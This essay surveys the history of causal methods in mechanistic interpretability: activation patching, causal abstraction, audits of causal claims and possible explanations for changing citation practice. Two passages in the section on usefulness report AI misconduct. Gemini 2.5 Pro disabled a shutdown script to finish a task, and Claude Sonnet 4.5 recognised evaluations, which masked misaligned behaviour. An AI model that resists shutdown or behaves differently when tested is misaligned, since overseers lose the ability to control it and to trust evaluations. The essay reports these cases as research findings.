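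Most circuit researchers had worked with attention heads or whole layers, which tend to do several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values as a sum of many "features", only a few active at a time. AI labs and independent researchers had recently applied this technique to language models. Marks and colleagues measured how much each feature matters using Pearl's indirect effect, and cited Vig and colleagues for its use on networks.

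Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from slopes, as in attribution patching, but made the estimate more accurate. Suppose the score is the square of a feature's value, and a patch raises that value from 1 to 3. The true change is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a change of 2 × 2 = 4. The average slope between 1 and 3 is 4, which gives the correct change, 4 × 2 = 8. Marks and colleagues averaged the slopes at ten points between the original and patched values, because the single-slope estimate was too low in the network's earliest layers.

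They tested the method on subject-verb agreement in a small model, Pythia-70M, using data adapted from an earlier causal study by Finlayson and colleagues, including Mueller and Belinkov. Fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. The comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because the error terms hold whatever the autoencoders fail to capture, and each can carry far more information than one neuron.

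The safety community's influence is clearest in the paper's main application. If people reward a model for answers they approve of, and approval always coincides with good behaviour in training, nobody can tell from the training data which of the two the model has learned to pursue. Marks and colleagues built a simpler case by training a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They found the 67 features behind its decisions, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and switched those off.

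| Classifier | Profession correct | Gender recoverable from its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| With 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| After further training on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% |

The test set was balanced, so 50% in the last column is chance. The edited classifier did as well overall as one trained on data without the bias. Marks and colleagues thank Nanda, Stephen Casper, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, among others, for discussing the ideas behind this experiment. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are two of the causal scrubbing authors.

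Marks and colleagues also cite Geiger's work and explain how theirs differs. Geiger's group starts with a hypothesis about the causal structure and looks for it in the network, whereas Marks's group wanted to find the structure without starting from a hypothesis.

### Grants and changes of job

Safety funders paid for part of this research, supporting four of the six authors. Marks had an alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation and one of the main funders of AI safety. Belinkov and Bau shared another, and Rager had money from Manifund, a platform through which donors support such projects. Belinkov also had Israeli science funding, while Mueller and Michaud had academic fellowships. On the other side of the illusion dispute, the charity AI Safety Support had helped fund Makelov and Lange.

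These grants show that safety money reached academics who did causal interpretability. They don't show that the money drew them to the field, since Belinkov had co-written the 2020 mediation study and both he and Bau had worked on causal tracing by early 2022. The money may have made it easier for them to work with people from the forums, but the acknowledgements can't show that either.

Some researchers also moved between the two communities, at least by employer. Aryaman Arora co-wrote Redwood's April 2023 path patching paper with three others. By January 2024 he was at Stanford and had co-written the reply to Makelov and colleagues. That year he was also first author of CausalGym, a benchmark on which DAS performed best, and he co-wrote the 2025 article on causal abstraction with Geiger and colleagues. Marks had moved the other way, from Northeastern to Anthropic, by August 2024. Rager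 had joined Northeastern by 2025.

Arora is the clearest link between the groups behind causal scrubbing and causal abstraction. But he is one person, and author lists don't show whether he learned about Geiger's work at Redwood or already knew about it when he arrived.

### Two surveys and two new titles

*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller and colleagues, is less of a joint work than it may seem. When it first appeared in August 2024, eight of its thirteen authors were at Northeastern, and only Marks was by then at an AI company. The survey organises the field by the kind of mediator researchers study, such as neurons, attention heads or directions, and treats them all within the framework of mediation analysis.

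*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, has a far broader mix of nearly thirty authors. They include people from the safety organisations Apollo Research, FAR AI and METR, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from universities including Northeastern, MIT and Tel Aviv. Geiger is a co-author, as are Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, two of the eight people who wrote the post and forgot to cite him, and Casper, who had complained about such omissions.

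Co-authorship of the review by Sharkey and colleagues is weaker evidence of agreement than usual, because Apollo Research wrote the synthesis on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, with a notice that it need not reflect any individual author's views. The review divides the field into reverse engineering, which means taking a network apart to find out what each part does, and concept-based interpretability, which means starting with concepts and looking for the parts that match. Marks and colleagues had already distinguished their own work from Geiger's in much the same way. Neither causal abstraction nor mediation analysis has its own heading in the review, though one heading is a warning that probes detect correlations, not causal variables.

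The academics' vocabulary changed more visibly. Two of their main texts acquired the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" between their first versions and publication:

| Text | First title | Published title |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (January 2023) | *Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) |
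| Mueller and colleagues (subtitle only) | *A History, Survey, and Theoretical Grounding of Causal Interpretability* (August 2024) | *Surveying Mechanistic Interpretability for NLP Through the Lens of Causal Mediation Analysis* (March 2026) |

Besides changing title, Geiger's paper grew from three authors to eleven, including Arora. The published introduction lists the two patching studies of 2020 among its examples of mechanistic interpretability, alongside the Circuits articles, causal scrubbing and Wang and colleagues' paper.

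In the first version of the survey, Mueller and colleagues wrote that their questions "motivate the field of causal interpretability". In the second, which they submitted to the journal *Computational Linguistics* in May 2025, the same questions motivate mechanistic interpretability, which they now equate with extracting causal graphs from a network. This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same version, which counts sparse autoencoders as mechanistic interpretability but calls them correlational. They seem to have adopted the other community's name for the field while still arguing for their own definition of it. A popular label also attracts readers, so the new titles alone don't show that their ideas had changed.

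Forum researchers also used causal vocabulary. Makelov and colleagues compare the parts of a network to variables in a causal model, citing Vig and Geiger, and list "interchange intervention" first among the alternative names for activation patching. Marks and colleagues went further by building Pearl's indirect effect into their method.

### A benchmark with two tracks

Researchers had been testing new methods on tasks and measures of their own choosing, which made the results hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability presented at ICML, set four common tasks:

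| Task | Example | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | 40,000 |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | About 75,000 |
| Multiple choice | Told that a box is brown, choose the letter beside "brown" | 260 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | School science questions with four possible answers | 7,500 |

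They chose the first two tasks because researchers had studied them heavily, and the last two because researchers had not. GPT-2 small, the model used in much of the early patching research, is 92% accurate on the first task and at most 10% accurate on any other. Methods that worked on it might therefore not work on other models, so the benchmark also uses models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, plus a small one that the team trained to contain a known circuit.

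In the first track, methods have to find the components and connections that matter for a task. The score starts from a ratio that Marks and colleagues had used:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty),

where each term is the model's preference for the right answer, and "empty" means that the researchers have disabled every component. Suppose the full model scores 4, the empty one 0 and a circuit 5, because the circuit leaves out a component that works against the right answer. Its faithfulness is 5/4 = 1.25. Whether that is good depends on the aim. If we want the parts that help the model, 1.25 beats 1, but if we want to reproduce what the model does, it is off by 0.25. Earlier researchers had often mixed these aims up, so Mueller and colleagues report a separate score for each. Both scores combine results from ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them,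 so that a method can't win by choosing a convenient size.

In the second track, the researchers start with a variable from a causal model, such as the position of the right answer, and test how well methods can locate it in the network. They check each proposed location with interchange interventions, as in causal abstraction.

Attribution methods and methods that train a mask to decide which connections to keep did best in the first track. DAS did best in the second, where features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. This is compatible with the work of Marks and colleagues, whose human raters found such features easier to interpret than neurons. DAS has an advantage in this test because it trains on the variable the researchers have in mind, while an autoencoder learns its features without that information.

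MIB drew on the forum community more for methods and tasks than for authors. It uses Redwood's "Mary and John" task and Nanda's attribution patching, and its preferred measure of the model's answer follows Zhang and Nanda. Most of its 23 authors came from universities, seven of them from the Technion, and none worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood. They call the basic operation "activation patching", though they note that "interchange intervention" is more exact. They also credit Vig, Geiger and the causal scrubbing post together for the argument that a component should only take values it would really produce.

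### Can a part do more than the whole?

DAS's high scores have since come into question for a reason similar to the one behind the illusion dispute. On CausalGym, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying a component's whole state, even though the whole state includes the part that DAS copies. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the output in the opposite direction.

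In the toy network, copying all three units raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Their formula puts the largest effect of any single direction at about 8.3, which would raise the output to 9.3. A method optimized for larger effects will tend towards that direction, although the network never produces such a change by itself.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen real models. With its usual training objective, DAS produced a far larger effect than the whole state just before the output. When they changed only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the entire input, DAS came close to that target. They conclude that most of the excess comes from the objective and that a larger effect is not, by itself, better evidence that a method has found a concept.

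Their argument supports Makelov and colleagues' caution about DAS without relying on dormant pathways, an explanation they describe as still in dispute. It also suggests comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole state, a check both groups could accept. CausalGym and MIB already include the whole-state patch as a baseline. The comparison can expose an inflated score, but it can't show whether the parts that cancel do anything in the network.

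## Do researchers who cite causal work also apply its standards?

By 2025, people from both communities were writing papers together using definitions from Pearl and Geiger, but they were a small part of the field. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe remarked that current mechanistic interpretability research "rarely makes reference to causality". They wrote that many researchers had come to call any inspection of a network's internals mechanistic. They were reporting an observation rather than a count, although they noted that Aaron Mueller had found the same thing.

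Researchers who cite causal work may not apply its standards. They can cite Pearl for the natural indirect effect, and even use his formula, without stating the assumptions behind their conclusions or heeding the warnings that come with the method. In 2026 two groups audited how carefully interpretability researchers make causal claims, but neither recorded whether the papers it audited cited the causal literature, so the audits are only indirect evidence on this question.

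### Ten papers and their assumptions

In statistics, a causal quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Suppose an economist compares the earnings of people who took a training course with those of people who did not. The difference is the effect of the course only if the two groups would have earned the same without it. Economists are expected to state such assumptions. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should too.

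For activation patching, they list three conditions. The patched components must account for all the causal routes to the behaviour, the patch must not activate a dormant parallel route, and the score must capture the behaviour the researcher cares about. The "illusion" that Makelov and colleagues describe would violate the second condition.

Lin and Liu coded ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing along four dimensions:

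| Dimension | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A. Claim in the abstract | An explicit causal claim, and a stated basis for identifying it | 0 explicit with a basis, 2 explicit without one, 8 implicit |
| B. Assumptions in the main text | A section on identification assumptions | 0 with a section, 6 with partial discussion, 4 with nothing explicit |
| C. Falsifiability | A test that could count against the claim | 0 with a test, 3 with a sensitivity analysis only, 7 with neither |
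| D. Substitution | A validation score offered as causal support, without a separate statement of assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

As an example of the fourth dimension, suppose a researcher reports that a circuit recovers 90% of a model's performance. This shows that the circuit can do most of the task but doesn't rule out other circuits that could do the same, so the score alone doesn't support calling the circuit the mechanism. The two papers that distinguished these claims were both mainly about how validation scores can mislead.

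Geiger co-wrote four of the ten papers, including both on causal abstraction. None of the four has a section on identification assumptions, and Lin and Liu judged that the two on causal abstraction partly substitute a score for those assumptions. They also found a partial discussion of assumptions in Wang and colleagues' paper, which cites little of the causal literature, and no explicit discussion in Conmy and colleagues' paper, which uses that literature more. These papers are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't suggest that researchers who know the causal work best are more likely to disclose their assumptions.

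The audit has serious limits. A single coder did the work, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so they do not offer the counts as estimates for the field. They also fault Wang and colleagues for not addressing the dormant-pathway concern, but Makelov and colleagues raised it a year after *Interpretability in the Wild* first appeared. A missing section is a weak sign of carelessness in a field where nobody expects one, so the six partial discussions are probably more informative than the ten missing sections.

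Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, but only from titles, abstracts and publication details. They report that none of the 30 has a dedicated section on assumptions and call this their robust finding. It is close to meaningless, because an abstract doesn't show whether the main text has such a section. They found substitution in 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the coders. Under the stricter rule, they found it in all three papers on causal abstraction and in two of the seven on activation patching. They suggest that published work on the failures of patching had made researchers who use it more careful.

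Perhaps only part of the economists' standard should carry over. Economists need assumptions largely because they can't rerun history, whereas anyone with a network's files can rerun the network. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's effect on one input, with one corruption, can be computed exactly. Researchers need assumptions when they go from that effect to a claim about other inputs, or claim that a circuit is the only one that matters.

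Building circuits from effects averaged over prompts is risky. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task and found that they varied a great deal from prompt to prompt. A hypothetical connection with an effect of 4 on half the prompts and 0 on the others would have an average effect of 2, which is not its effect on any prompt. Circuits built from such averages changed substantially after small changes to the data or settings. Researchers seldom report this uncertainty, even though reporting it is an ordinary statistical standard that requires no theory of causation.

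### 186 claims on Pearl's ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, audited the strength of researchers' wording. They used Pearl's ladder of causation, which sorts questions into three rungs. Take a model that sometimes refuses harmful requests:

1. Association: can we predict from a layer's values whether the model will refuse?
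2. Intervention: if we change those values, does the model refuse more often?
3. Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, which the model answered, would a different value have made it refuse?

Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its wording. In their scheme, "correlates with" belongs on the first rung, "mediates" on the second, and "encodes" or "the circuit" on the third. If a researcher trains a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" whether a noun is plural, the method is on the first rung and the claim is on the third.

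Excluding one conceptual claim, 99 of the remaining 185 claims (53.5%) had a gap, which was one rung in 76 cases and two rungs in 23. Lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to be the reason, since the rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%). Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers had the lowest, 35%.

Joshi and colleagues chose papers to cover the main methods, but they did not formally stratify the sample and have not published the list. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, made the main annotations under human oversight. The researchers checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, and 84% of those needed no correction. When they stopped counting 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrasing, the share of claims with a gap fell to 47%, so they regard 47–54% as the robust range.

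Their own checks suggest a wider range. They gave seven language models the same claims and instructions, and the models found gaps in 34% to 66% of the claims. Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt.

Joshi and colleagues are not consistent about the rungs either. Their coding rules put "encodes" on the third rung, but the checklist they offer other researchers puts it on the first. Interchange interventions count as evidence for the second rung in the rules and for the third in the checklist. This matters because most of the gaps were of one rung, typically between a second-rung method such as patching and third-rung language. There is a good case for moving some patching results up to the third rung, because a network can run twice on the same prompt, once with the patch and once without, which directly shows what would have happened on that prompt. Even so,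 such a result doesn't justify calling something "the circuit" if that means the only one.

So the audit is better evidence of loose vocabulary than of bad experiments. Joshi and colleagues agree, and warn against citing their rate as a reason to distrust the findings. They coded "may encode" on the same rung as "encodes" because they wanted to measure what a reader might take from the wording.

### When components interact

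Researchers can miss components if they neglect a warning from mediation analysis that the effect passing through one mediator can depend on the state of the others. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a June 2026 paper by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, works out what this means for activation patching. Mueller is an author of this paper too.

In the OR case from Heimersheim and Nanda's guide, the output is A OR B, and both components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Putting the corrupted A into the clean run leaves the output at 1. Putting the clean A into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1, which is the full effect.

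Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the first result, a drop of 0, the natural indirect effect. They call the second, a rise of 1, the pure indirect effect. (Pearl's term covers both, so this is a narrower use of it.) The two differ by an interaction:

natural indirect effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

0 = 1 + (−1).

We can see where the −1 comes from by writing A OR B as A + B − A × B. Raising A from 0 to 1 then changes the output by 1 − B, which is 1 when B is corrupted and 0 when B is clean. Other ways of combining A and B give other interactions:

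| Output | Drop when the corrupted A enters the clean run | Rise when the clean A enters the corrupted run | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction disappears in the last row because A contributes the same amount whatever B does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove more generally that the interaction is negligible if the network is almost linear between the clean and patched values. The interaction can grow as those values move further apart.

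They measured interactions in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of "Mary and John" prompts, with corrupted prompts in which no name was repeated. Restoring one of the heads that copy the correct name into the answer raised the corrupted run's score by 2.575, but corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered the score by only 0.294. It ranked first of 144 heads by one measure and twelfth by the other. Four backup heads, which behave much like the name-copying heads, fell further, from ranks between 4 and 12 to ranks between 15 and 128.

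Ranking heads by the effect of restoring them also misses part of the circuit. Nine heads that help the model notice the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 when the researchers corrupted them in the clean run. When the researchers restored them in the corrupted run, they ranked between 19 and 139, because these heads have an effect only if certain later components are also working. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads, so a researcher who kept the top 26 on either list would miss some of them.

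Choosing a different corruption doesn't solve the problem. With the like-for-like word replacement that Zhang and Nanda recommend, the interactions shrank and the two rankings nearly agreed, but all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26. Measuring every interaction isn't feasible either. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups, and the model is tiny by current standards. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting interactions as information about how components work together, instead of trying to remove them.

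Researchers had partly reached this point without the theory. Heimersheim and Nanda connected the OR case to backup heads in 2024. They still expected an important head to remain visible after its backups compensated, because a study of another model had found that backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. But the name-copying head in GPT-2 kept only 11% of its effect (0.294 out of 2.575). The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the head clearly lost more of its effect than Heimersheim and Nanda's rule of thumb suggests.

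Wang and colleagues had gone even further in 2022 by disabling whole groups of heads together, which is how they discovered the backup heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that this kind of search predates the now common practice of ranking components one at a time, and that several of the choices behind the original study have since gone out of use. Although its citations were patchy, the 2022 paper met a higher standard on this point than many later papers that could have cited the mediation literature in full.

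### Is usefulness a better standard?

Some researchers reply that causal rigour is the wrong goal. The best-known statement of this view comes from Nanda, who had done as much as anyone in his community to credit the causal literature. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues propose judging research by proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that track progress towards making advanced AI safe.

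They based this on their own experience with sparse autoencoders, which they worked on for much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed a network's activations, but felt that they learned little from this about whether the autoencoders were useful. They learned more from tests on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this mostly proved false.

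Nanda and colleagues recommend the simplest method that works, provided it is "appropriately rigorous", and doubt that studying internals is inherently more rigorous than studying behaviour. In one of their cases, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They tested a causal hypothesis by changing the prompt, without looking inside the network.

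Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), who include Saphra and Wiegreffe, take a similar position in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They want the field to judge research by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability. Their criteria for changing a model's behaviour still include several that a causal researcher would recognise. Intervening on a component should have the predicted effect, leave unrelated behaviour unchanged, and work in other settings.

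Joshi and colleagues respond directly to Nanda's team. They argue that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other explanations of what the network is doing that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They point to the classifiers built on autoencoder features, which failed on new data. They think a theory of identification would have made that failure predictable.

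Nanda and colleagues treat the same failure as a success for practical testing, and it supports their view better than the causal one because their test revealed the problem, while Joshi and colleagues explained it afterwards. The case for causal methods would be much stronger if researchers could use them to predict which findings will fail to generalise. Joshi and colleagues list a version of this as an open research question, asking whether causal theory can be used to predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will carry over to.

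Christopher Potts, who helped develop causal abstraction, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that it has already proved useful by improving methods for steering language models from the inside. If so, researchers don't have to choose between the two aims. But the improved methods may still not be the best available. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and ordinary fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

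Practical measures can also mislead. The forum post *Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the DeepMind team's change of direction, but warns that the harder researchers optimize a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal. The team had already noted, for example, that a lie detector that catches only open statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception.

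The team's main example shows how far usefulness can replace causal rigour. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal values, and the rate rose to about 8%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a case where an incomplete explanation was enough to produce a concrete change relevant to safety.

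This was enough to show that the 0% could not be taken at face value as a measure of alignment. It is harder to tell whether 8% is a good estimate of how the model would behave if it did not recognise the prompt as a possible test. The estimate assumes that the direction represents only the recognition of tests. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues raise the possibility that it also represents concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would create the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. They doubt that this happened but say it is important to check. One way would be to subtract the same direction on prompts that the model already treats as real. If misbehaviour rises there too, subtracting the direction does more than suppress the recognition of tests.

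This is the kind of assumption that Lin and Liu want researchers to write down, and here a practical conclusion depends on it. In a companion post, Google DeepMind researchers say one of their goals is to be able to "rigorously determine" what lies behind a model's harmful action, which is a causal question whether or not they cite Pearl.

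## What else could explain the change in citations?

Forum and lab researchers began to credit the causal literature in early 2023, a few months after readers first pointed out the overlap. Those comments may have prompted the change, but in the same period referees at major conferences also began to review these researchers' work, newcomers got new reading guides, and people started using language models to look for references. Researchers may also have forgotten to include some of the missing citations, as academics also do.

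### Did referees ask for the references?

Peer review is a plausible explanation, because alignment-forum researchers first had to satisfy referees at top conferences at about the time their citations improved. *Interpretability in the Wild* appeared at ICLR in 2023. According to one forum reader, it and Nanda's study of modular addition were jointly the first mechanistic interpretability work at a top conference. That is true only of work from the forum community, since Geiger's 2021 paper had already appeared at NeurIPS.

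The same reader had helped reply to the paper's referees, and described the exchange in a comment under the companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 Small*. One referee noticed that the paper defined its task incorrectly. The paper said that the model should complete the sentence with "Mary", but measured only whether the model rated "Mary" above "John", which it can do while giving both names a low probability. The referee also objected to comparing the circuit with the full network by their average scores, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The conference's programme chairs asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and said the claims had to be justified or toned down.

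The objection about averages was sound. Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the paper, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, and its performance varied widely from prompt to prompt. The average score was 50% of the original, with a standard deviation of 57%. In a stricter test, the average was 22%, with a standard deviation of 64%.

None of the criticisms in the reader's comment concerns missing references. Someone may still have asked for some, because the reader wrote quickly and picked out the criticisms that seemed most impressive. But some of the authors knew both academic lines of work by the start of November 2022, when the preprint appeared, so they probably didn't need a referee to tell them about Vig and Geiger. Peer review seems to have improved this paper's claims more than its bibliography.

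Two later papers also show little sign of a referee's influence. Conmy and colleagues cite Pearl and Vig where they explain which connections between components count as direct and which as mediated. They cite Geiger for treating a model as a graph of computations, and again for the swap. Authors who add a reference to please a referee usually put it in the related-work section, so citations used to explain the method were more likely their own idea. Four of the paper's five authors did part of the work at Redwood Research, where they could have learned of both literatures from colleagues. ICLR accepted Zhang and Nanda's paper for 2024 with an abstract that uses Geiger's term, "interchange intervention", but cites only Vig, so if a referee did object, the authors didn't change the sentence.

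Some of the improvement happened without any referees. Nanda corrected his account of who invented activation patching in a post on his own website. The causal scrubbing author who admitted forgetting Geiger expected to fix the omission in a preprint, which needs no referee's approval. Researchers may cite more carefully in a preprint because they expect to submit it later, or because a paper is supposed to have references, so the format could have an effect before any referee saw the text.

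Academics do get this kind of help from referees. In 2020, Vig and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS the gender-bias study that the forum community later overlooked. A referee told them that they had left out related work, and they promised to add it.

Stephen Casper thinks the lack of peer review matters. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he criticised an Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders for leaving out earlier research on interpretability illusions, including a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, even though the paper's method seemed prone to these illusions. He wrote that peer review normally mitigates such problems. That is plausible, and the missing work was relevant to whether readers should believe the results. But the published papers above show that referees can let incomplete attribution through.

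The ACL used to restrict when authors could post preprints of papers under review, which discouraged some forum researchers from submitting to its venues. It dropped the restriction in early 2024, too late to affect the corrections of early 2023. After that, the change could have exposed more of these researchers to referees who knew the NLP literature. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe still described forum researchers as rare visitors to ACL venues at the end of 2024.

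Conference review also ends when a paper is published. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a platform where researchers could post critiques, replications and negative results of each other's work at any time, and authors could revise. The forums already have part of this, but nobody added Geiger to the causal scrubbing post after readers mentioned him in the comments. So a platform for permanent review would also need a way to get authors to act on comments.

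One commenter called *Interpretability in the Wild* a favourite paper of 2022, but found it hard to read and guessed that it had "suffered somewhat from trying to conform to peer review". The commenter tends to recommend other resources for learning the techniques. This is sensible teaching advice, but readers who follow it can miss the paper's citations. The companion post, for example, is easier to follow than the paper but names neither Vig nor Geiger.

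### What newcomers were told to read

In his February 2023 complaint, Casper reported that people in the safety community often told newcomers to dive into projects instead of reading much. He agreed that there is no substitute for experience, but thought such advice produces blind spots.

His report is hearsay from a critic, though a well-placed one, and nobody has counted how often newcomers received the advice or followed it. At least one newcomer to interpretability did not follow it, and replied that they had spent the past week skimming the broader literature on explaining AI systems. They also complained that the Alignment Forum's knowledge of causality was largely "frozen at Pearl's 2008 textbook". If so, many forum researchers had the background to understand mediation analysis and causal abstraction but had missed the research that applied these ideas to neural networks.

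The guides newcomers read may have had more influence than any advice to skip reading. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular tutorials and guides to mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022, citing one by Nanda from 2024 as an example. A reading list that starts in 2021 leaves out the gender-bias study and the BERT study, both from 2020. It can still include Meng and colleagues' paper on causal tracing, which would then look like the origin of patching.

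Nanda's 2024 annotated reading list puts the most important papers in bold and recommends reading all of his summaries, then choosing a few papers to study in depth. He thinks reading a summary may be about as good as skimming the paper. This is a practical way into a field with far too many papers for anyone to read closely. It also means that newcomers get much of their history from one person's selection and notes, so Nanda's corrections and omissions can both affect many people at once.

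Heimersheim and Nanda showed an earlier version of their patching guide to MATS trainees in July 2023, nine months before they published it. They also provide a PDF, which they describe as "easier to cite", so by 2024 they were thinking about how academics would refer to a forum text.

Students can now begin with the causal literature. Geiger's course slides, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with Saphra and Wiegreffe's four meanings of "mechanistic", then cover activation steering, causal mediation, causal abstraction and the design of counterfactual inputs. A student taught this way would learn mediation analysis as a basic topic rather than as another name for activation patching.

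Changes in reading advice probably can't explain the first improvements. The researchers who wrote better related-work sections in 2023 were mostly established, and some of them wrote the reading guides themselves. Nanda corrected his own attribution before he published the 2024 list. The guides more likely explain what happened next, including why some newcomers still credit activation patching to a recent guide or to no one.

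### Could language models have found the papers?

Language models could be particularly useful for this kind of search. Someone who searches for "activation patching" will miss a paper that uses only "interchange intervention", but a good assistant could recognise the operation from a description and supply the other name. However, ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, and early chatbots were poor at finding real papers, so they are unlikely to have caused the corrections made in the next few months.

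If language-model search tools had since become the main influence on citations, we would expect the most recent texts to cite earlier work best. The opposite was true in the small sample of ten texts compared earlier, where two of the three from 2025 and 2026 cited neither academic line of work when introducing activation patching. This is weak evidence against a large benefit from these tools, because the sample was hand-picked and we don't know which authors used a language model to search.

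Mistakes in the references also can't establish who used a language model. Language models are known to invent references, and the garbled citation in the *reward-lens* paper could be an example. But people also make such mistakes when they cite from memory or copy badly, as Nanda did with the title of the gender-bias study.

A language model may also repeat the attribution that is most common in its training data. If most tutorials credit Meng and colleagues with inventing activation patching, a researcher who asks a model where the method came from may get the same answer. This would be harder to notice than an invented reference, because the paper is real and the date is correct.

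### How much do academics forget?

Forgetting played some part, since one of the causal scrubbing authors said that the team had forgotten to cite Geiger. But the same team remembered to credit unpublished work by the Alignment Research Center. Researchers are more likely to remember work that they and their colleagues discuss, so forgetting and isolation can together cause an omission.

To know whether forum researchers forgot earlier work unusually often, we would need to know how often academics do. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) provide part of that baseline in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a network of 185,384 papers from every paper published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, along with the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them. They also surveyed 138 people who work in NLP and read several hundred papers by hand.

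One measure in a study of whether interpretability and analysis research influences the rest of NLP is the chance that a random paper from one subfield has more citations than a random paper from another. Comparing averages would be misleading because a few papers receive most of the citations. Suppose one group has papers with 1, 2 and 30 citations and another has three papers with 3 each. The first group averages 11 citations and the second averages 3, but the paper from the first group has more citations in only three of the nine possible pairings. In 2023, a random interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from the same year.

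Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Among survey respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60% said it had given them research ideas. The NLP interpretability literature was therefore known within its own field, so a general lack of readers can't explain its obscurity elsewhere. It also grew from 90 papers at the two conferences in 2020 to 160 in 2023, which made it easier to come across but harder to keep up with.

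Like forum researchers, academics also cite work that has little influence on what they do. Mosbach and colleagues found that many new methods build heavily on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers from other subfields cite such findings without being driven by them. Similarly, some forum researchers list Geiger's papers as further examples of patching but never use a causal model.

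Their network records only the citations that exist, so it can't be used to measure how often academics leave out a paper they should have cited. Someone has to read both papers to judge that a citation is missing. The network would also be a poor guide to the forum community, because it starts from two NLP conferences and a search of academic papers will miss many forum posts. Even a high rate of forgetting among academics would not explain why forum researchers forgot less after 2022, because something had to remind them.

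### A study that could separate the causes

A useful study would start with every paper and post from 2021 to 2026 that swaps internal values between two inputs, under any of the operation's names. It should not find them through citations of Vig or Geiger, since that would miss the texts that don't cite them. It would also need to save each text's earliest version, because authors often revise preprints and posts.

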